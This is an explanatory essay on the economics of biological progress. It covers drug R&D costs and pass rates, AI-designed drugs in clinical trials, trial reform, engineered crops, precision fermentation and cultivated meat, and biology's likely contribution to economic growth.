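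Research spending has risen too. Members of PhRMA, the American industry association, spent about $100 billion a year on research in the early 2020s. With 50 approvals a year, that is $2 billion a drug, or about $1.5 billion in 2010 dollars, which is somewhat better than in 2010. But small companies outside PhRMA now discover many of the drugs, so the full cost per drug is higher. Scannell describes a modest improvement in his essay, but in the interview he says drugs per dollar are flat. Either way, research is far less productive than it was in 1950.

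Patients have also benefited less than the recovery suggests, because the average new drug now treats fewer people. Companies have turned towards rare diseases, many of which have a single genetic cause that researchers can identify and copy in the laboratory. Cheap DNA sequencing has probably helped drug development most with these diseases.

Returns on drug research remain weak outside one class of drugs. The consultancy Deloitte estimated that the largest companies could expect a 5.9% return on their research in 2024, but only 3.8% without GLP-1 drugs, the new treatments for obesity and diabetes.

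### From target to approval

A project usually starts with a target, most often a protein that plays a part in the disease. Chemists find a molecule that acts on the target, then alter it until it is potent, lasts long enough in the body and has few other effects. Researchers test its safety in cells and animals. Trials in people follow in three phases, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives their usual sizes, citing the FDA. In Phase I, researchers check safety and dose in 20 to 100 people. In Phase II, they give the drug to up to several hundred patients to look for signs that it works. In Phase III, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients.

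Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published a detailed model of this process in 2010. Its cost estimates are out of date, but the proportions are still useful.

| Stage | Years | Cost per project, $ million | Share that pass | Projects needed per approved drug | Cost per approved drug, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4.5 | 13.5 | 51% | 24 | 219 |
| Cell and animal safety tests | 1 | 5 | 69% | 12 | 62 |
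| Phase I | 1.5 | 15 | 54% | 8.6 | 128 |
| Phase II | 2.5 | 40 | 34% | 4.6 | 185 |
| Phase III | 2.5 | 150 | 70% | 1.6 | 235 |
| Regulatory review | 1.5 | 40 | 91% | 1.1 | 44 |
| Total | 13.5 | | | | 873 |

In this model, about 12% of the drugs that enter trials win approval. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a 2026 review, puts the figure at about 10%, and multiplying the FDA's rough pass rates for the three phases gives about 6%. A project that passed every stage at the first attempt would cost about $264 million, so around 70% of the $873 million pays for failures.

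Investors also expect a return on money they tie up for a decade. At 11% a year, that return doubles the cost to about $1.8 billion. Later estimates vary widely, partly because companies publish so little. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* compares an average of $1.3 billion, based on public accounts for 63 drugs mostly from small and medium-sized firms, with an average of $2.8 billion, based on confidential data from ten large firms.

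If better tools halved the cost of everything before human trials, the cost of an approved drug in Paul's model would fall by $140 million, or 16%. Doubling the share of drugs that pass Phase II, from 34% to 68%, would save $297 million, or 34%, because companies would need to start only half as many projects for each approval, halving every cost up to and including Phase II. Raising the pass rate from 34% to 45% would save as much as halving the costs before human trials. Counting investors' returns gives more weight to the early stages, but doubling the pass rate would still save 40%, compared with 23% for halving the costs before human trials.

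Faster discovery has a similar limit. Even if the first two stages took no time, a drug would still need eight years to get through trials and review.

### Predictive validity

Most drugs that fail in people had looked promising in cells and animals. The natural remedy is a better model of the patient, such as a mouse with a form of the disease, human cells in a dish or a computer program. Scannell and Bosley define a model's predictive validity as how closely its ranking of possible drugs would match their ranking in patients. They measure it as a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the model gives no useful information.

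A small improvement in predictive validity can be worth more than testing many more molecules. Suppose researchers test 1,000 molecules, scores follow a bell curve, and they choose the best one. Its score will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. Its expected quality in patients is that score multiplied by the correlation:

expected quality of the chosen drug = correlation × best score

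With 1,000 molecules tested and a correlation of 0.4, the chosen drug will on average be 1.3 standard deviations better than a typical molecule. Testing 10,000 molecules would raise this to 1.5. Testing 1,000 but improving the correlation to 0.5 would raise it to 1.6.

Scannell and Bosley's simulations gave similar results. Raising the correlation by 0.1 often outweighed testing ten times as many molecules, and sometimes a hundred times as many. In one simulation, researchers put candidates through four tests in turn, and a tenth of the initial candidates would have worked in patients. With correlations of 0.9, they had to screen 22 candidates for each good drug, and 9% of those they chose did not work. With correlations of 0.3, those figures rose to 739 and 52%.

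This may explain why better tools did not produce more drugs. Mice with bacterial infections and animals with high blood pressure were good models, so they led to good drugs, which became cheap generics. Companies then had little reason to keep using those models. The diseases still worth pursuing commercially, such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, have models that predict poorly. A slightly worse average model could cancel out much of the gain from faster chemistry and sequencing.

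The theory fits the history well, but nobody has measured whether average predictive validity fell. Researchers can't calculate the correlation for a disease until they have tried many drugs in patients, and by then the information is less useful.

Evidence from genetics supports the idea that better predictions matter. Eric Minikel and colleagues reported in 2024 that a drug was 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to approval if human genetic evidence linked its target to the disease. This evidence comes from people rather than mice, and cheap sequencing has made much more of it available. That is a good reason for optimism, although genes explain common diseases less clearly than rare ones.

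Companies also have a weaker incentive to develop better laboratory models than to develop new molecules, which they can patent. Once early trials show that a model has led to a good target, competitors can design their own drugs for that target without having paid for the model. About 1,500 cancer drugs were in human trials in 2018, and Scannell writes that nearly everyone involved considered the laboratory models behind them inadequate.

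The start-up Markov Bio agrees that medicine is still stagnating despite rapid progress in tools for measuring and altering cells. It proposes training AI to predict how cells respond instead of looking for explanations that people can understand. That may work when the cells resemble the patient's disease, but Scannell warned in his interview with Lubroth that when they don't, AI "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second".

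### Vaccines, obesity drugs and gene editing

Several recent medicines are much better than the average of the past few decades. They improved different parts of the process.

The Covid vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna are mainly an example of faster testing. Both use messenger RNA, which instructs the body's own cells to make a viral protein. Moderna settled on its design within days of seeing the virus's genome and injected its first volunteer about two months later. But the design relied on slow earlier work. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had published a way to stop messenger RNA from provoking a harmful immune reaction in 2005, and other researchers had spent years studying related viruses. During the pandemic, companies prepared for each trial phase before the previous one had finished, while governments paid for factories and doses that might have proved useless. Both vaccines prevented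 about 95% of symptomatic cases in trials. Few other drugs will have such generous funding or so many infections to speed up their trials.

GLP-1 drugs are a better product that took a long time to arrive. They imitate a gut hormone, identified in the 1980s, that affects appetite and blood sugar. Pfizer dropped an early GLP-1 project around 1990, partly because it doubted that diabetics would want another injection besides insulin, a doubt that faster sequencing would not have removed. The FDA approved the first drug of this type for diabetes in 2005 and semaglutide for obesity in 2021. In a large trial, people taking semaglutide lost an average of 15% of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2% on placebo. A later trial found that it cut heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 20% in overweight people with heart disease.

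Rivals are now following quickly. Roche's enicepatide, which imitates GLP-1 and a second hormone, produced 15.5% weight loss at 48 weeks in Phase II, according to The Biotech Times' *Roche enicepatide hits both Phase II endpoints in T2D and obesity* (2026). That result would have been astonishing fifteen years ago, but enicepatide may now have to compete with cheap semaglutide as patents expire. New obesity drugs will eventually face the Beatles problem too, because they will have to improve on effective older drugs that have become cheap.

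Casgevy, the first approved CRISPR treatment, is also a better product, but it was not developed unusually fast. Doctors remove a sickle cell patient's blood-forming cells, edit them to make the fetal form of haemoglobin, and return them. In the main trial, 29 of 31 patients had no severe pain crises for at least a year. The treatment reached the market eleven years after researchers turned CRISPR into a programmable tool, which is about the normal time for a drug. It also started from unusually good evidence, because doctors already knew that sickle cell patients who naturally keep making fetal haemoglobin have milder disease. Its effect on public health is small so far. The American list price is $2.2 million, and patients need harsh chemotherapy before receiving the edited cells.

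The clearest case of both faster discovery and faster testing is the base editor that doctors in Philadelphia made for one baby, KJ Muldoon, in 2025. His liver could not dispose of ammonia because of a rare mutation. The six months from diagnosis to treatment included tests in cells and animals and the FDA's review. After three doses he could eat more protein and needed half as much medicine. With one patient and no comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the editor, and the doctors do not call it a cure.

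A conventional trial is impossible when almost nobody else shares a patient's mutation. In November 2025 the FDA's leaders therefore proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway, which would let regulators approve custom treatments after successes in several patients. This could help many people with rare liver and blood diseases, but it would do little for Alzheimer's or most heart disease, where no single gene edit corrects the cause.

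### AI-designed drugs in trials

As of November 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. Several were in the last stages of testing, though people disagreed about which of them count as AI-discovered or AI-designed.

| Drug and company | Disease | What the computer did | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, Takeda | Psoriasis | Simulated physics and used machine learning to assess 13,000 molecules | FDA decision due in early 2027 |
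| Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine | Lung scarring | Proposed both the target and the molecule | Phase III, main results expected in 2029 |
| GB-0895, Generate Biomedicines | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody for a known target | Two Phase III trials, results expected in 2028–2029 |

Zasocitinib has the best results. In two Phase III trials, 69–71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on placebo. This is good evidence that computers can help make a better molecule. But the drug acts on a target that researchers already knew, so it is weak evidence that AI can find new ways to treat disease. A research head at Nimbus, the company that discovered the drug, rejects the description "first AI-approved drug".

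Rentosertib is a more demanding test, because its target was new to the disease. In a Phase IIa trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. The trial was small and short, and most patients didn't receive the highest dose. Insilico says it took about 30 months to go from choosing a target to the first trial in people, roughly half the 5.5 years in Paul's model. Even with this faster discovery, the project, which began around 2019, will have taken about ten years by the time the Phase III results arrive.

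Other AI-discovered drugs have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug did not get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

Madura Jayatunga and colleagues made the best-known count of AI drugs' trial results in 2024. Of the drugs that had finished each phase, 21 of 24 passed Phase I and 4 of 10 passed Phase II. The Phase I pass rate is well above the usual one, but the Phase II sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The researcher Zhao Yu told the journalist 吴 for *AI制药为何仍不能颠覆药物研发？* (2026) that 40% is close to the industry average, but the same article gives an average of 25.6% for new molecules.

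One would expect this pattern if AI had improved chemistry more than biology. Phase I mostly tests whether a molecule is safe, which depends heavily on its chemistry. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps the patient. In Paul's model, raising the Phase I pass rate from 54% to 85%, with no change in later phases, would cut the cost of an approved drug by about 17%. That would help, but it would reverse little of a hundredfold decline.

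If AI supplies many more drug candidates without improving their chances in Phase II, the candidates will have to queue. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares this to driving a Ferrari towards a toll booth with one slow lane. Investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug development this decade. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that a 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". That judgement is fair about results so far but less useful as a forecast, because drugs now in Phase II started with the much weaker AI of several years ago.

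A different use of AI may already have produced a better treatment. Merck and Moderna announced in 2026 that a personalized messenger RNA therapy, given with Merck's cancer drug Keytruda, had met its goals in a Phase III melanoma trial. Patients who received both went longer before their cancer returned or spread. Software chooses which mutations in each patient's tumour the therapy trains the immune system to attack. Primack and Rychlewski object that this is a decision about individual patients rather than a new way of developing drugs, but ordinary cancer drugs often fail to hit the right target for each patient.

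### Cheaper trials and safety

Since trials and review take most of the time and more than half of the money, reforming them is an obvious remedy. Robert Nelsen, a biotechnology investor, told Primack and Rychlewski that the industry needs regulatory reform as well as better data. Nelsen would profit from cheaper trials, but Paul's model supports the point. In the model, halving the cost of Phases II and III would cut the cost of an approved drug by 24%, a larger saving than halving the cost of discovery would bring.

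Trials catch drugs that every earlier test misjudged. Pfizer's torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol, as intended. But when Pfizer stopped a Phase III trial of about 15,000 people in 2006, 82 people taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the control group. A regulator that relied on cholesterol levels would have approved it for millions of people.

Large trials are also the only way to detect rare harms before a drug goes on sale. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has a 95% chance of including at least one case. With 1,500 people the chance is 78%, and with 300 it is 26%. The need for large trials limits how much time better drugs could save, contrary to part of Amodei's forecast. Zasocitinib's benefit is so large that a trial with about 15 people in each group would probably have detected it, but would have shown almost nothing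 about the drug's safety.

Approving drugs on weaker evidence has a mixed record. Under "accelerated approval", the FDA can accept an early sign such as a shrinking tumour, but the company must later confirm that patients benefit. In a 2024 paper, Ian Liu and colleagues examined 46 such approvals for cancer drugs. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown that only 43% of them helped patients live longer or better. The policy gave some patients with no other option extra years of life, but others took expensive and toxic drugs that may not have helped.

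In February 2026 the FDA's leaders said they would normally require one main trial instead of two. If the two trials cost the same, dropping one saves about 13% in Paul's model. An ineffective drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial by luck, and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. The higher risk is tolerable when the single trial is large and well run, but dropping a trial also means fewer people take the drug before it goes on sale.

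Making trials simpler is a safer reform than making them smaller. Britain's RECOVERY trial of Covid treatments used short forms to enroll patients in ordinary hospitals, and followed them mostly through existing health records. Within about 100 days it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. It also showed that hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were prescribing, didn't work. RECOVERY was easier than most trials because it tested familiar drugs and could count deaths within a month, but companies could also use short forms and routine records in trials for many other diseases.

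*AI's next pharma challenge* (Davis Plüss, 2026) reports that drug companies hope AI will make trials faster too. Bijan Salehizadeh, another investor, expects AI to help mostly with statistics and paperwork for regulators, but thinks the large costs come from negotiating with hundreds of hospitals, recruiting patients and checking their data.

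## Biology outside medicine

Makers of food, chemicals and fuel don't need ten years of clinical trials, so better biological tools could pay off sooner for them than for drug companies. Their main difficulty is price. A patient with sickle cell disease has few alternatives to gene editing, but a plastic made by microbes has to compete with ordinary plastic, which sells for about a dollar a kilogram.

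### Engineered crops

Farmers have grown engineered crops widely since 1996. Nearly all these crops resist insects, tolerate herbicide, or both. Insect-resistant plants make a protein, originally from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), that kills certain caterpillars and beetles. Herbicide-tolerant plants survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds.

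*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) pooled 147 studies of soybeans, maize and cotton. The table gives the averages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Difference from conventional crops, % | Insect-resistant | Herbicide-tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | +25 (18 to 31) | +9 (2 to 17) |
| Quantity of pesticide | −42 (−52 to −31) | +2 (−20 to 25) |
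| Cost of pesticide | −43 (−52 to −35) | −25 (−34 to −17) |
| Total production cost | +5 (0 to 11) | −7 (−16 to 3) |
| Farmer's profit | +69 (46 to 91) | +64 (−25 to 153) |

Insect-resistant crops clearly help farmers, who lose less of their harvest to pests and spray less insecticide, although the plants' potential yield is no higher. Herbicide-tolerant crops mainly make weed control cheaper. Farmers use about as much herbicide as before, but glyphosate often costs much less than the products it replaced.

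Yield gains were 14 percentage points higher in developing countries, where pests often do more damage. They were also 12 points higher in journal articles than in other reports. Klümper and Qaim note that some of the other reports fall short of scientific standards, but journals may also be more likely to publish striking results. For an insect-resistant crop in a rich country, their regression predicts a yield gain of about 18% in a journal article and 6% in other reports. Industry funding made no significant difference to the reported gains.

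In 2016 the US National Academies found little evidence that American crop yields had risen faster since engineered crops arrived than before. Both findings can be right. American farmers already controlled pests fairly well, and protecting a crop from caterpillars gives only a one-time increase in yield. Some insects and many weeds have since evolved resistance, so seed companies have to keep adding traits to preserve the gains.

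Gene editing usually changes a plant's own DNA instead of adding a gene from another species, and several governments have relaxed their rules for it. England's new rules took effect in November 2025, but a US court had struck down a similar relaxation a year earlier. An edited tomato with extra GABA, a compound said to lower blood pressure, has been on sale in Japan since 2021. American companies have sold edited soybeans with a healthier oil and mustard greens with a milder taste, though neither became a large business.

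These products improve nutrition or taste rather than yield. In May 2025 India's agricultural research council announced two gene-edited rice varieties and said one yields 19% more than its parent, a figure critics dispute. No gene-edited crop yet has a record on farms comparable to Bt cotton's.

### The price of a batch

Much of biological engineering outside medicine takes place in steel tanks, where yeast or other microbes feed on sugar. Engineers give the microbes genes that let them turn some of the sugar into a chosen product. The product's cost depends mainly on how much of it the microbes make from each kilogram of sugar (the yield), how concentrated it becomes, how long a batch takes, how large the tank is, and how hard the product is to purify.

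GFI Europe's *Pathfinding towards precision fermentation viability* (2025) estimates the cost of making alpha-lactalbumin, a milk protein used in sports powders and infant formula. GFI Europe, which promotes alternatives to animal products, warns that real costs may differ from its estimates. In its example, a tank holds 80,000 litres at harvest, with 20 grams of protein per litre, or 1,600 kilograms of protein. Purification loses 13%, which leaves about 1,400 kilograms.

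Each kilogram of sugar and other nutrients costs $0.60 and yields 0.13 kilograms of protein. The nutrients for one batch cost about $7,400. Labour, equipment, energy and other costs bring the total to $24 per kilogram of protein, or about $34,000 a batch. Infant formula needs purer protein, and the extra purification raises the cost to $100 a kilogram and reduces the batch to 1,120 kilograms of protein.

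The table shows what a batch would earn if the tank produced other things at the same cost. The food prices come from GFI Europe, and the diesel price is a rough figure before tax.

| Product | Cost of a batch | Price per kilogram | Sales value of a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactoferrin, a costly milk protein | $112,000 | $400 | $448,000 |
| Alpha-lactalbumin for infant formula | $112,000 | $123 | $138,000 |
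| Alpha-lactalbumin for sports powders | $34,000 | $29 | $41,000 |
| Alpha-lactalbumin for general food use | $34,000 | $15 | $21,000 |
| Oleic acid, a common fat | $34,000 | $4 | $5,600 |
| Diesel | $34,000 | $1 | $1,400 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to fats and fuels, because microbes can make them at higher yields and concentrations. But chemistry limits how much improving the microbe can help. Sugar is more than half oxygen by weight and diesel contains almost none, so a microbe has to get rid of the oxygen, mostly as carbon dioxide, which also wastes carbon. Even a perfect microbe would get only about 0.3 kilograms of diesel-like fuel from a kilogram of sugar. If sugar costs $0.60 a kilogram, the sugar alone for a kilogram of fuel would cost $2. Polyethylene, the most common plastic, has the same problem.

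Ethanol is the main exception among fuels. It contains oxygen, and ordinary yeast can turn sugar into nearly half its weight in ethanol. Even so, the American ethanol industry owes much of its growth to federal rules that require refiners to blend renewable fuel into petrol.

Roland Berger's *The promise of precision fermentation* found that costs level off once tanks reach about 300,000 litres, and that the concentration of the product matters more than tank size. Better microbes also do little to make purification cheaper. GFI Europe estimates that improving the yield, concentration and tank size by half, and halving the price of sugar, would cut the cost of food-grade protein from $24 to $12, but the cost of the purer version only from $100 to $86.

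Expensive products tend to have small markets. GFI Europe compared costs with prices for 39 proteins and fats and found 16 that looked viable, 14 of them proteins. The market for high-purity alpha-lactalbumin is about 3,700 tonnes, which twenty of these tanks could supply in a year. For four of the 16, the output of one small plant would exceed the size of the existing market.

### Insulin, rennet and enzymes

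The oldest successes are products that are valuable in small amounts. Drug companies once extracted insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. Scientists at Genentech and the City of Hope hospital made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it in 1982. Cheesemakers used to get chymosin, the main enzyme in rennet, from the stomachs of calves. Regulators approved a version from engineered microbes in 1990, and most American cheesemakers now use it. A little chymosin curdles a large vat of milk, so its price per kilogram hardly affects the price of cheese.

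Enzymes for detergents and animal feed are cheaper, but many need little purification. *Driving down costs* (Eastham, Bess and colleagues, 2025) cites two estimates, $2.30 and $3.50 a kilogram, for industrial enzymes sold unpurified. The only four published estimates for purified food proteins run from $11 to about $15,000 a kilogram, and most assume smaller factories than companies use. Common food proteins sell for $5 to $20 a kilogram. The Danish company Novonesis, which sells enzymes and microbes, had sales of about €3.8 billion in 2024 and is comfortably profitable.

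Newer drug ingredients fit the same pattern. According to Stanford University, the company Antheia brewed thebaine, a starting material for the overdose treatment Narcan, in 116,000-litre batches. Each batch contained about a tonne of thebaine, enough for roughly 100 million doses. Even if a batch cost $1 million, the thebaine would add only a cent per dose.

### Zymergen, Amyris and Ginkgo

Zymergen raised more than $1.3 billion to replace materials made from oil. Its only product on the market was Hyaline, a clear film for electronic screens. In 2021 the company told investors that the display market for Hyaline was worth over $1 billion, according to *In the Matter of Zymergen Inc* (2024), an order from the SEC, the American stock-market regulator. Zymergen's own sales team put the figure at $42–100 million. More than 99% of the larger estimate came from uses where customers had already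 rejected the film as too expensive or unnecessary. The estimate was based on a price of $100 a square metre in those markets, where the leading films cost about $20.

At least three major customers also dropped out of Zymergen's near-term sales forecasts because of technical problems and delays. The company abandoned its Hyaline film in November 2021 and went bankrupt in 2023. It settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the agency's findings. Price and demand were the main obstacles, though the film also had technical faults. The failure is weak evidence about fermentation, because Zymergen launched Hyaline with an ingredient made by ordinary chemistry and planned to switch to a fermented one later.

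Amyris had better science. Its founders engineered yeast to make a precursor of the malaria drug artemisinin, and the drug company Sanofi began large-scale production in 2013. But *Nature* reported in 2016 that Sanofi's version cost $350–400 a kilogram, while artemisinin from plants had fallen below $250. Amyris also tried to make diesel but cut back its fuel plans in 2012 after struggling to increase production. It then moved into cosmetics ingredients and its own beauty brands, and filed for bankruptcy in 2023 with about $1.15 billion of debt.

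Kathy Fortmann, who took over in 2024, blames the cost of advertising those brands and poor control of cash. In AgFunderNews' *Amyris CEO on the post-bankruptcy re-boot*, Fortmann says that Amyris would still develop a biofuel microbe for a customer but would never use its own factory to make the fuel. She adds that customers generally won't pay extra for a product because it is green. Two years after leaving bankruptcy, Amyris was still not profitable. Problems with scale-up and price held back its fuels, and bad management caused much of the later damage.

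Ginkgo Bioworks designs microbes for other companies in its automated laboratories, and it often accepted royalties or shares in the customer as part of the payment. It went public in 2021 at a value of about $15 billion, lost more than 95% of that by 2024, and then announced that it would lay off over a third of its staff. A comment on *What's behind the synbio bust* points out that Ginkgo had real customers, including several large drug companies. But Ginkgo earned royalties only when its customers' products sold, and too few did. Demand was the main obstacle. Designing a microbe is only one part of bringing a product to market, so even excellent design could not make a cheap chemical profitable.

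Smaller companies failed for similar reasons. LS9, a biofuel company that investors valued at $200 million in 2011, sold for $62 million in 2014 (C&EN, 2024). BioAmber, which made a chemical for plastics, went bankrupt in 2018 after finding few customers. *Synthetic biology startups face a 'reckoning'* (Service, 2024) reports that companies that focused on drugs and specialized markets did better.

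### Cultivated meat

Cultivated meat, which companies make by growing animal cells in tanks, is harder to produce than most fermented products. Animal cells divide about once a day, while yeast can divide every two hours, so the meat needs more time in the tank. The cells also need expensive nutrients. The equipment must be extremely clean, because bacteria grow much faster than animal cells and a single bacterium can ruin a batch.

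GOOD Meat, which sold the first cultivated chicken in 2020, planned a factory with several 250,000-litre tanks. In 2022 it began building a smaller S$61 million plant in Singapore, but never opened it. *GOOD Meat's Singapore cultivated meat assets seized, set for auction* (Watson, 2026) reports that court officers have seized the unused equipment, including a 6,000-litre tank, and will auction it on December 15. Josh Tetrick, GOOD Meat's chief executive, said in 2025 that factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars would not be profitable. He thinks the industry needs factories that cost about $100 million and still make tens of millions of pounds of meat.

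AgFunderNews' *Cultivated meat deep dive* reports that investment in the sector fell from $989 million in 2021 to $55 million in 2024, then rose to $83 million in 2025. Believer Meats, the only company with a large factory, closed in December 2025 even though American regulators had approved its chicken. Upside Foods has since bid $50 million for the factory.

Bruce Friedrich, who founded the Good Food Institute, blames cultivated meat's setbacks on slow regulators and a lack of capital rather than on the science. His best evidence in *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic* (2026) is the fall in costs. The first cultivated burger cost €250,000 in 2013. Its maker, Mosa Meat, says it has since cut costs 100,000-fold, to about €8 a pound by Friedrich's calculation. Another advocate, Zak Weston, reviewed cost estimates from five companies and concluded that the companies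 could match the cost of ordinary meat with their current cells and nutrients if they had commercial-scale factories.

The progress is real, but nobody has made cultivated meat profitably in such a factory. The main obstacle is the cost of scaling up. Regulation has delayed some companies, and several American states have banned sales, but Believer failed even after winning approval. Prospects also depend on which meat a company tries to replace. Steven Finn, an investor in the sector, points out that ordinary chicken can cost as little as a dollar a pound and sees more promise in bluefin tuna, which is expensive and scarce.

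### Whether the losses are growing pains

New industries often lose money for years before costs fall. Many solar panel makers went bankrupt in the early 2010s while panels were becoming cheap. The consultancy BCG argues that fermentation costs could fall in a similar way if companies shared standard factories, each with at least two million litres of capacity, instead of designing a new one for every product.

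Fermented food proteins could plausibly become competitive on price. In GFI Europe's example, sugar and other nutrients account for only about $5.30 of the $24 cost per kilogram, and concentrated whey proteins sell for $8 to $18. Cheaper factories and better microbes could close that gap. The argument is much weaker for diesel and common plastics, because the sugar alone can cost more than the product sells for. Every new fermented product also needs its own microbe and often its own purification method, whereas solar panels are nearly identical, so manufacturers can apply what they learn at one factory to the next.

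Recent news about food proteins is mixed. A company that licenses technology for making beta-lactoglobulin, another milk protein, told the trade magazine Protein Production Technology that it had already matched the market price and that the industry now needed more factories. The company profits if others believe this. Perfect Day, which makes milk proteins without cows, said it would start operations at a new factory in India in the second half of 2026, according to AgFunder's *Konscious Foods and Meatable cease operations, Mosa Meat raises $17.6m*. In the same week, the fungus-based meat company Meati was shutting its factory in Colorado.

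Governments could pay for shared factories that private investors now avoid. Stanford University argues that the United States has relied too heavily on private money for such foundational work. The Biden administration set a goal of meeting at least 30% of the country's demand for chemicals through biological manufacturing within 20 years, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in March 2025. Some public support continues through BioMADE, a group funded by the Defense Department that is building pilot plants in several states. These plants let companies test production in larger tanks before paying for their own factories.

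## How much biological progress could add to growth and welfare

Biological progress could raise productivity and give people longer, healthier lives. These two gains can differ greatly in size, though the argument for biology often treats them as one. A cure for Alzheimer's disease, for example, would do little for output per hour because most patients have retired, but few inventions would be worth more to the families affected.

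### What biology could add to productivity

By Hulten's theorem, an industry's productivity gain raises national growth only in proportion to the industry's share of the economy. Biology would therefore need either a large share of the economy or very fast productivity gains to make up the 1.1 percentage points that American labour productivity growth lost in the 1970s.

Biology's share of GDP depends on how broadly biology is defined. In 2020, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, estimated that biotechnology made up 5% of American GDP. SynBioBeta's *New McKinsey Report Sees A $4 Trillion Gold Rush* puts the figure at about 7.4% if it includes goods that companies could make biologically but don't. The table applies the rule to these shares and to others based on narrower and wider definitions.

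| Industries | Share of GDP, % | Effect on national growth of 2 extra points a year | Extra points a year needed to add 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription drugs sold by pharmacies | 1.6 | 0.03 | 69 |
| Biotechnology | 5 | 0.10 | 22 |
| Biotechnology and goods it could replace | 7.4 | 0.15 | 15 |
| Health care | 18 | 0.36 | 6 |
| Health care and all goods | 38 | 0.76 | 3 |

(The rule strictly uses sales, which are often larger than an industry's share of GDP, so the true effects could be somewhat larger.)

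The last row is close to the most that biology could achieve, and it assumes that biology speeds up progress in car factories as much as in drug companies. The health care row is more realistic, but to make up the 1.1 points on its own, health care would have to improve faster than broadcasting and telecommunications have. So far, productivity in hospitals and nursing homes has hardly grown.

Official figures might also miss the gain. If one injection replaces years of hospital visits, nurses can do other work, which is a real improvement in productivity. But if statisticians measure health care by counting treatments instead of patients cured, they will record less health care and more of whatever the nurses now produce, and GDP will hardly change.

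A similar calculation gives a higher upper limit for AI than for biology, because AI can affect more of the economy than biology could under any plausible definition. The highest forecast in the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, by Anton Korinek and colleagues in 2026, is 2.1 percentage points a year. It assumes that AI affects half of all tasks and that firms use it for 60% of the work in those tasks.

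### McKinsey's forecast

The best-known forecast for biology is *The Bio Revolution*, a 2020 report by the consultancy McKinsey. It lists about 400 possible uses and estimates that they could have a direct impact of $2 trillion to $4 trillion a year worldwide within ten to twenty years. Brynjolfsson's survey implies that digital goods are worth about $2.8 trillion a year to Americans alone, so SynBioBeta's claim that numbers like McKinsey's are far bigger than the economic impact of the internet is doubtful.

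World output was about $85 trillion in 2020. If McKinsey's whole estimate were extra GDP and arrived evenly over fifteen years, it would add between 0.15 and 0.3 percentage points a year to world growth. The actual addition would be smaller, because the estimate includes better health, much of whose value GDP leaves out. Even on McKinsey's numbers, biology would offset only a small part of the slowdown in rich countries.

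It is too early to call McKinsey's forecast wrong, because the period it covers has barely begun, but the early signs are mixed. McKinsey expected more than half of the impact to come from outside human health, mainly from farming, food and consumer products, and many of the companies in those markets have since struggled or gone bankrupt. Medicine has done better. GLP-1 drugs had sales of roughly $70 billion in 2025, which is extraordinary for one class of drug. Reaching $2 trillion would take nearly thirty such classes, though sales understate what a good drug is worth to patients.

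McKinsey also wrote that science conceivable in 2020 could address at least 45% of the world's disease burden. It gives no date for when this might happen, so the figure can't support a growth forecast.

### Longer careers and larger bills

Better health can raise output by letting more people work. If the average career lengthened from 40 years to 42, GDP would eventually be about 5% higher, which would add 0.16 percentage points to annual growth if the change took thirty years. Output per hour would hardly change, but longer careers would help reverse the fall in the share of Americans in work, which Vollrath blames for most of the slowdown in the growth of income per person.

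Goldman Sachs estimated in 2024 that GLP-1 drugs, by making workers healthier, would raise American GDP by 0.4% if 30 million people took them and by up to 1% if 60 million did. In a November 2025 poll by the health research group KFF, about 12% of adults were taking one, or some 32 million people, so the 0.4% gain may already be under way. Spread over ten years, that gain would add 0.04 percentage points a year to growth, too little to detect in the national figures.

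Longer lives also cost governments money. An American who reaches 65 can expect to live about 20 more years, so if people lived a year longer and retired at the same age, spending on Social Security, the public pension, would eventually rise by about 5%, or a quarter of a percent of GDP. Someone who works for 40 years and is retired for 20 could keep the same ratio of work to retirement by working for eight months of the extra year. Mokyr points out in City Journal that the retirement age of 65 dates from a time when lives were shorter, and that technology already helps older people to see, hear and walk for longer. But people can work longer only if the extra time is healthy, and the average American now spends about ten years in poor health.

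New treatments rarely save as much as they cost. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2024 that covering GLP-1 drugs for obesity under Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, would by 2034 cost about $4,300 a year per user and save about $650 on other care. The Trump administration has since negotiated a price of $245 a month, or about $2,900 a year, which is still more than four times the expected saving.

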